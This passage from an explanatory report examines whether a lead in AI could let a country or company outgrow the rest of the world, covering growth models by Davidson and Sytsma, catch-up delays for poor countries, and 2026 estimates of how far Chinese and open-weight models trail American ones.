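where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is the number of years since the start and *k* is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite in year 1/(*kY*₀). No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe the years before some limit slows growth down.

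If the leader started with eight times the follower's output and *k* were 1/320, the leader's output would become infinite in year 40.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 1.07 | 15 |
| 36 | 80 | 25% | 1.13 | 71 |
| 39 | 320 | 100% | 1.14 | 281 |

The two economies follow the same curve, with the follower 280 years behind. That gap never changes, but each year of it means a larger difference in output as growth speeds up. In Davidson's less extreme example, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

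The equation describes today's countries poorly. In the table, the follower initially grows at only 0.3% a year because it is small. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, but it doesn't grow at an eighth of the American rate, because British firms can use ideas and buy machines from the rest of the world. The argument therefore holds only if something forces a follower to rely on its own output.

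Outgrowing all others also requires growth to accelerate. In their review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the effects of automated research. Growth slows as ideas get harder to find, but better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. If the two effects that speed growth up are together strong enough, growth becomes explosive. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to send output towards infinity within six years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists expect AGI to speed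 up growth far less than this.

### More than half of world output

A small country that trades can grow as part of a larger economy. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while everyone else kept trading with each other, the others would grow three times as fast as the United States by Davidson's equation. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He doubts that the United States could reach that share by threatening to stop trading, because doing so would hurt the United States most.

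Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces one dollar for every three that the rest of the world produces. If its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce eight dollars for every three, or about 72% of the total. With the same relative rise, China would go from about 20% to two-thirds.

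The arithmetic is right, but Britain's rise took four centuries and began long before industrialization. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose about threefold between 1700 and its peak around 1870, and less than twofold between 1820 and that peak. The United States would produce about 52% of world output if it matched the rise from 1700, and about 39% if it matched the rise from 1820. An eightfold rise is possible if AI matters more than steam did, but British history is weak evidence for it.

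A group of allies would not need such a rise. By Forethought's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if any member left. South Korea and Taiwan, which are not on the list, would add a little more. A bloc with such a small majority would also increase its lead slowly at first. By the equation, a bloc with 51% of output grows only about 4% faster than one with 49%, for example at 3.12% a year compared with 3%.

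### Doing without foreign suppliers

Even a country with most of the world's output depends on foreign products that it can't easily replace. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If the United States cut off all trade, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML has learned before it could make such chips itself.

Davidson accepts that ending trade would cause a large economic loss but thinks that a country might do it anyway. Suppose that ending trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so, and could then outgrow the others. If its output were doubling every year, or even every week, the country would soon recover the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell and only grew more slowly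 for a time. Just threatening to withdraw might win it a trade agreement that preserved its lead.

This argument assumes that ending trade hurts everyone equally. Suppose instead that the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and falls to a third of that, while the rest of the world keeps half of its 40. Each side then produces 20 units, and the leader no longer has a majority. The chip industry makes this a serious possibility for the United States, because ASML is in the Netherlands and TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, is in Taiwan. An alliance that included both places would be much stronger than the United States alone.

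### Could followers still copy the leader?

Of the objections he considers, Davidson finds copying the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. A country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to prevent such copying, which Davidson suspects would be extremely hard. Rivals can learn from the answers of the leader's AI, or buy a robot or a phone and take it apart. They can even learn from an announcement. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it made similar systems much easier to build by publishing a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with.

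The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI can supply ideas and instructions, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines an American AI telling German workers how to make advanced robots in an existing German factory. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the German firm's business, the firm might keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax the firm's output.

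To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer. Each sale benefits both firms, but the rest of the world also learns something from it, and neither firm has a reason to take that into account. Davidson thinks a government would need unusual unity and determination to block such sales. He can imagine this happening in two cases. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend existing controls on AI chip exports to try to outgrow authoritarian countries. China and its partners could do the same if China led.

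Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of the essay. He repeated his argument that leaks and spying would not speed up along with the leader's research, and added that, for the same reason, the leader's products would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had copied them. He thought rivals might even learn less than before, because no human employees would know the most sensitive secrets and no human spy could join a research team made up entirely of AI systems.

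Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. Someone who copies a design starts with more clues than its inventor had, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. They were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that, for at least several months, only one country would have AI far better than people, while Davidson assumed that others would be using similar AI or could buy access to it.

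Davidson then conceded that a lead of six months might be too much for followers to overcome while AI software was improving explosively. But he expected followers to obtain AI about as good as the leader's once that phase ended, and thought they could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took many years. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already control more than half of the world's useful output by then. Their disagreement depends largely on how fast machines could build more machines, and there is no direct evidence about that yet.

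If the leader's own discoveries would make it grow ten percentage points a year faster than its follower, and copying closes 2% of the gap (measured in logarithms) each year, as Barro's figure implies, the gap settles where the two effects cancel, at 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5. The leader is then about 150 times as rich (e⁵). If copying were ten times as fast, the gap would settle at 0.5, and the leader would be only about 1.6 times as rich. The historical rate of catching up was enough to limit gaps when countries' growth rates differed by a point or two, but it would not be enough in an AI boom.

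### Partners who might be next

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world could later split, with a majority of its members leaving the others behind. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners, and so on. If each new majority were as small as possible, only two people would remain after seven rounds. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

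Davidson doubts that this would always prevent a bloc from forming. A shared ideology could hold it together, and its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. These are reasonable answers, although a shared ideology has often failed to keep allies together. The Soviet Union and China, both communist states, fought on their border in 1969.

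Technology cannot improve forever, so even a country far ahead of the others would eventually reach a limit, and the others could then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Space offers far more energy than the earth, which receives less than a billionth of what the sun emits. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, and would then stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything, because rivals would have strong reasons to claim their own share, unless the first to arrive could keep everyone else out.

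Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Before losing that monopoly, it would have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would pass that total if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrived, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. He later became somewhat less sceptical, because the race might start when the company's AI was far better than the first AGI. The government would also have to allow this, despite having strong reasons to intervene.

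### When feedback is stronger than catching up

Davidson's equation assumes that a larger economy grows faster. Sytsma's RAND model, the source of the term "decisive economic advantage", is instead designed to find the conditions under which having a lead would widen it. It tracks three gaps between a leading and a lagging bloc: the quality of their technology, how widely their economies use AI (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps are in logarithms, so zero means the two blocs are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

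Each gap can shrink or grow on its own. Copying narrows the gap in technology, but that gap may widen if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The gaps also affect each other. Wider use improves the technology, better technology is used more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware. A shortage of hardware would limit how widely the leader can use AI.

The model is simplest when there is enough hardware, investment responds quickly and the leader's initial advantages have ended. With *x* for the technology gap and *z* for the deployment gap, the yearly changes are

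change in *x* = *λₓx* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*.

A negative *λₓ* or *λ*₂ means that the gap tends to close by itself. The terms *β* and *ρ* measure how much deployment improves technology and how much better technology increases deployment. Both gaps eventually close if

*λₓ* + *λ*₂ < 0 and *λₓλ*₂ > *βρ*.

The gaps must tend to close on their own, and this tendency must be stronger than the boost that technology and deployment give each other.

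For example, suppose both gaps start equal and copying shrinks each by 20% a year, so that *λₓ* and *λ*₂ are −0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, each gap regains 10% a year from the other and shrinks by 10% overall. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, each gap regains 30% and grows by 10% a year. Copying is equally fast in both cases, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement in either. A leader could therefore gain a decisive economic advantage without recursive self-improvement if it learned enough from using AI.

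A shortage of hardware makes it harder at first for the leader to outgrow the others, because it can't put all its AI to use. But the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use more AI and learn more from it, while the follower cannot afford to keep up. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. If the gaps in technology and deployment are already growing, slow investment delays the result but doesn't prevent it.

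Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, and each run covered 20 years. The leader's head start lasted from three months to two years. The shares in the table vary with the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gaps tend to close | 20–24% |
| The gaps tend to widen, but the leader is less than 100 times as rich after 20 years | 16–38% |
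| The leader becomes at least 100 times as rich within 20 years | 39–62% |

A leader that starts level with its rival must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to become 100 times as rich as the rival in 20 years. In 96% of the runs where this happened, the technology gap was self-reinforcing (*λₓ* was above zero). Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on the hardware moat, and two depended on deployment and technology improving each other without a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it.

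### What the follower could do

Sytsma then tested two ways for the follower to respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's AI research and limit its supply of chips and other hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to stop other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The next table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within 20 years.

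| Response | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing AI. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, because less feedback is driving the gap while it is small.

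He does not explain how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such measures. The bloc would have to control something the leader badly needed and could not soon replace, as the Netherlands controls ASML's machines. So far, the United States has mostly used its lead to restrict China's access to chips, whereas in the model the weaker side restricts the stronger one. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

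### Why the simulation results are not probabilities

The 39–62% figures in Sytsma's table reflect the range he chose for *λₓ*, so they shouldn't be read as the probability of a hundredfold gap. He drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were positive, which means the technology gap reinforces itself. He also assumed that *λ*₂ is always negative, so whenever *λₓ* is positive, *λₓλ*₂ is negative and can't exceed *βρ*, and the gaps must widen. The same is true when hardware is scarce. About 62% of the runs were therefore bound to diverge. In the remaining 38%, the gaps closed more often than they widened.

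Splitting Sytsma's results by whether AI is self-reinforcing removes the effect of this choice. An even draw would give about 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing AI and 1,500 without it. A hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of the first group, or 78%, and in 82 of the second, or 5%. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the technology gap will reinforce itself, the model implies about a 13% chance of a hundredfold gap. That rises to about 42% if they think the chance of self-reinforcement is 50%, and to about 70% if they think it is 90%. These figures still assume that all his other ranges are right.

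The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on strong assumptions. Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates AI research and that this makes its software improve four times as fast. He also assumed that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains unavailable to the follower. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, much of that advantage might disappear.

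Some researchers think that AI progress will probably feed on itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips. But accelerating progress would not necessarily widen the leader's advantage, because two rivals could both accelerate while the follower stayed six months behind.

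Head starts in Sytsma's model can be very large too. At the top of his range, a two-year head start makes the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's and its deployment about seven times as great. If investment adjusts quickly, these advantages multiply, making the leader about 55 times as rich as the follower before any feedback occurs. Most head starts are much smaller, but this helps explain why longer ones so often end in a hundredfold gap.

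If the gap in logarithms doubles every seven years, a leader that starts twice as rich becomes 4 times as rich after seven years, 16 times after fourteen and 256 times after twenty-one. In reality, the feedback might weaken long before then. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap could stop growing at a very large but finite size.

Some of the runs labelled "decisive" also produced only a small lead. In runs where the gaps tended to widen but did not reach a hundredfold difference, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. The United States has a much larger advantage over most countries today, and it does not dominate them. The gap in these runs might become enormous after a century, but the model would have to stay accurate for that long.

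Different assumptions can even favour the follower. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated competition between the United States and China. The United States kept its lead in output as long as AI served mainly as a tool for human workers. Once AI agents could produce goods and services independently, growth depended more on how many agents each country had and how capable they were. China then narrowed the gap and could overtake the United States under some conditions. This is also a simulation rather than a forecast, but it shows that the first country to benefit from AI may not be the one that can expand its use fastest.

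### A fixed delay

The gap between a leader and a follower can widen even if the follower eventually adopts everything the leader has. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this idea to poor countries. Income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though the benefits of industry eventually reached Mali.

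In the essay's model, an economy consists of many tasks that either people or machines can do. Growth speeds up as machines take over a larger share of the tasks. This share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest tasks remain. Poor countries follow the same path some years later.

Wages are one reason for the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. If machines must be ten times cheaper to compete with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later (3 × log₂10).

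The central scenario uses this ten-year delay. Rich countries take 15 years to automate fully, after which their economies grow at 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. A short calculation gives roughly the same answer. If growth would otherwise be about 2%, automation adds 16 percentage points, so a ten-year delay lowers income by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5.

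Whether the gap lasts depends on how growth changes. If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the fivefold loss is permanent. If the boost fades, poor countries still get it after rich ones have slowed down, so they catch up. If growth in rich countries keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. Poor countries might also grow faster than rich ones after the transition, as they do in Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, but Coefficient Giving warns against relying on this because expensive machines are harder to copy than ideas.

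A fixed delay may be too optimistic for the poorest countries. Rasmus Andersen, a researcher who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity. The few poor countries that caught up with the richest usually started with low-wage manufacturing, which robots might now take over. But most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. By the essay's own account, its argument also matters much less if robots can't do most physical work.

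The model is more informative about poor countries than about rivals for world power, because it counts China among the leaders. At the same growth rates, a one-year delay would reduce a rival's income by only about 15%. A one-year delay would produce a hundredfold gap only if the leader's output grew a hundredfold in that year.

### War, alliances and politics

None of these models includes a government that sees another country pulling ahead and uses force to stop it. Davidson deliberately leaves out military action. Sytsma warns that his model measures income rather than military or geopolitical power, and that it has no countries outside its two blocs that could join one or change sides. Coefficient Giving attributes a country's delay to costs, although a government could also lengthen it with sanctions or shorten it with aid.

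Other countries would have most reason to act early, before the gap became too large. A leader with 60% of world output would face opponents who still had 40%, and it would probably have to restrict trade openly to increase its share. They could respond with sabotage, a blockade or war. Nuclear weapons would also protect some of them. American output is already about fifteen times Russia's, but the United States cannot safely try to conquer Russia.

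Alliances could help either the leader or its rivals. A member of the American-led group might leave for a better deal elsewhere. Countries outside the group might form their own bloc, or compete to join the leader's because they would gain more from its technology than from opposing it.

Domestic politics might also keep a leading country from trying to outgrow the others. Davidson expects many Americans to object to impoverishing other democracies, and companies would lobby to keep their foreign customers. A government might also prefer faster growth now to a larger share of world output later. But a leader could outgrow the others without choosing to if its technology improved too fast for them to copy and they kept buying its products because each purchase made them richer.

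## How large the leads in AI are now

The leading American AI companies have spent most of 2026 within about two months of each other. By most estimates, the best Chinese models and the best models that anyone can download are four to eight months behind. These gaps have widened and narrowed since 2023 with no clear trend.

### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The simplest way to measure how far a follower lags is to count the months since a leading model first reached the follower's current score.

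The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI (2026) estimated model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. It scaled ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 800. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro did roughly as well as GPT-5, which puts the gap at about eight months.

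The measured lead can depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern for downloadable models in general, putting them 8–10 months behind on private tests but 4–6 months behind on public ones.

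The size of a lag also depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That puts it five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, or more than eight months behind GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

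News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts put it at 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

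Once a test becomes easy for all models, the gaps between their scores shrink even if the gaps in ability don't. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 91% on a widely used set of difficult science questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

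### The American companies

The lead among American companies changes hands often. According to scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, both released in April, each matched a level that a competitor had reached about two months earlier. The differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the order is uncertain.

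By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch also tested these two models and four others on real tasks from its own office, and none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

The timing of discoveries is a second way to measure the distance between AI companies. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, 23 November 2026. Mathematicians had been unable to solve this problem, which concerns the limits of efficient calculation, since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

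This is good evidence that neither company was years ahead in mathematics, but weaker evidence that neither was months ahead. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish it as soon as a rival publishes one, so one of them may have finished its proof some time before publishing it. Test scores also depend less on luck than the result on a single problem does.

### Chinese and downloadable models

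Most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now come from China. So the gap between countries overlaps considerably with the gap between open and closed models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several dated estimates of how far open models trail. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

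| Period or date | Follower | Months behind | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Chinese models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open models | 3 | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Open models | 4 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber skills | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Open models, cyber skills | 4–7 | Semafor |
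| October 2026 | Open models, cyber skills | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

In July 2026, the US lead over China in AI seemed to some observers to have vanished. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old, on the Artificial Analysis index. Only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an eight-month lead might have collapsed.

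The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, reports that K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models in government tests. Those tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so K3 may have been closer in other areas.

Earlier gaps also opened and closed quickly. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, about two points below the best American model. By December, Gemini 3 Pro had raised the American record to 154.0, while new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had not passed Qwen3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 then partly closed the gap in April. Measuring the gap only in July or only in December would have led to opposite conclusions about its direction.

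### What a few months are worth

The gap in capability has grown even though the lag in months has held steady. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A model seven months behind the leader therefore trails by almost twice as many points as it would have at the earlier pace.

AI models can get much better at cyberattacks in that time. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described attacks on the institute's hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models in July, never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra, out by mid-September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, broke in on every completed run.

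The result is a poor guide to real attacks, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It is better evidence that a follower half a year behind could lack an ability that the leader can already use reliably.

### How followers keep up

Followers can read published research, hire a leader's staff, train on its models' answers or start from open weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods could make up for having a tenth of a leading company's computing power. These methods close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, and leaders also read papers, hire people and study open models.

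Followers have copied some breakthroughs quickly without a detailed description of the method. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile.

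Researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer companies, but Epoch thinks the richest probably end up with the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Followers seem to gain most from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. About 4 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, are enough to pass on much of the reasoning skill of DeepSeek's R1 model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

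Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, and distillation cannot give very small models all of the original model's ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

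Open weights let a follower skip much of the expensive training by adapting someone else's model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so an advance by one soon reaches the others, and American companies can study it too.

### What slows them down

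American companies and the US government have recently restricted two of these channels. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia's chips there without importing them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the early effects, mostly from anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The model is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved, and the chip rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Some Asian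 data centres are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones.

Longer intervals between a company's releases would increase its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the leader at release as the last. Suppose a company's model is four months behind on the day it comes out. If the next one arrives six months later, the lag grows to ten months by then and averages seven. If the next one takes a year, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole, because another company may release a model in between.

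Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic about Chinese companies' prospects. Both predictions were made within days of the rule, and Chinese companies have adapted to chip controls before. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times as large.

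Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI hardware to improve substantially by 2030, but thinks export controls will limit how far it can expand.

It is hard to tell how much the earlier controls achieved. Chinese models stayed about seven months behind during the several years the controls were in place, which could mean that the controls did little or that they prevented China from catching up. Epoch wrote in April that the overall gap in computing power had probably not changed much, and that this was why the gap in capability hadn't either.

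### Money, computing power and users

The leaders' advantage in resources is far larger than their lead in months suggests. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, while Z.ai's revenue in all of 2025 was $105 million. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index as reported by Caixin Global. The index also lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, though China leads in research publications and robots.

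Followers seem to have overcome much of this disadvantage. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, so it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold (12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 4). If spending were all that mattered, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's budget would be about 20 months behind, but Z.ai was only about six months behind in June, by CAISI's measure. Distillation, copying and more efficient design may account for most of the difference, although a company's total spending is only a rough guide to what it spends on its best model.

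Followers may also be ahead in one kind of use. Luong argues that Chinese companies' low prices and open weights have created a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. In Sytsma's RAND model, such use helps the leader pull away, but here it would help the follower catch up.

It is unclear how strong the loop is. A developer learns little from customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines, unless those customers publish their improvements. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, but most people who use Claude don't access it through OpenRouter.

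### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

A company whose AI greatly sped up its research could turn a two-month lead into a much larger one. The leading companies give mixed accounts of whether this has started.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, though one of its newest models had exceeded that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

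The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, although a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. AI might do a large share of the work while progress stays at its old pace because the remaining problems are harder.

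Figures on how much code AI writes can easily make its effect on research speed look larger than it is. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to use figures Anthropic published for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

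Asking employees has not settled the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic asked the questions. In November METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, the estimate is subjective and covers one company. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. This suggests Anthropic has learned something about using AI for research that rivals could copy.

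The gaps between companies do not yet show that having a lead in AI helps a company extend it. Open models were three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026, a difference well within the uncertainty of the method. Followers also use AI in their research, including models they buy from the leaders. Epoch judged in April that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expects that to change within a few years, which would most benefit the companies that can afford to run the most copies of the best models.

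### Models the public has not seen

All the estimates in months compare models that companies have released or shown to testers. A company's best model may still be in its laboratory, where its own researchers can use it. Globaia notes that METR's measure of progress at Anthropic was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

The gap between public releases differs from the real gap only if companies hold their finished models back for different lengths of time. If a leader and a follower both wait three months, the public gap is accurate. If the leader waits four months and the follower one, a public gap of six months means a real gap of nine. American companies have more reason to wait, because outsiders can train on a model's answers as soon as it is available, but competition limits how long these companies can hold a model back.

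## What strategists conclude about an AI lead

A country with a lead of a few months in AI could dominate the world only if it also widened that lead enough, turned better AI into better weapons and more production, and found a way past other countries' nuclear weapons. It would have to do all this before its rivals stopped it.

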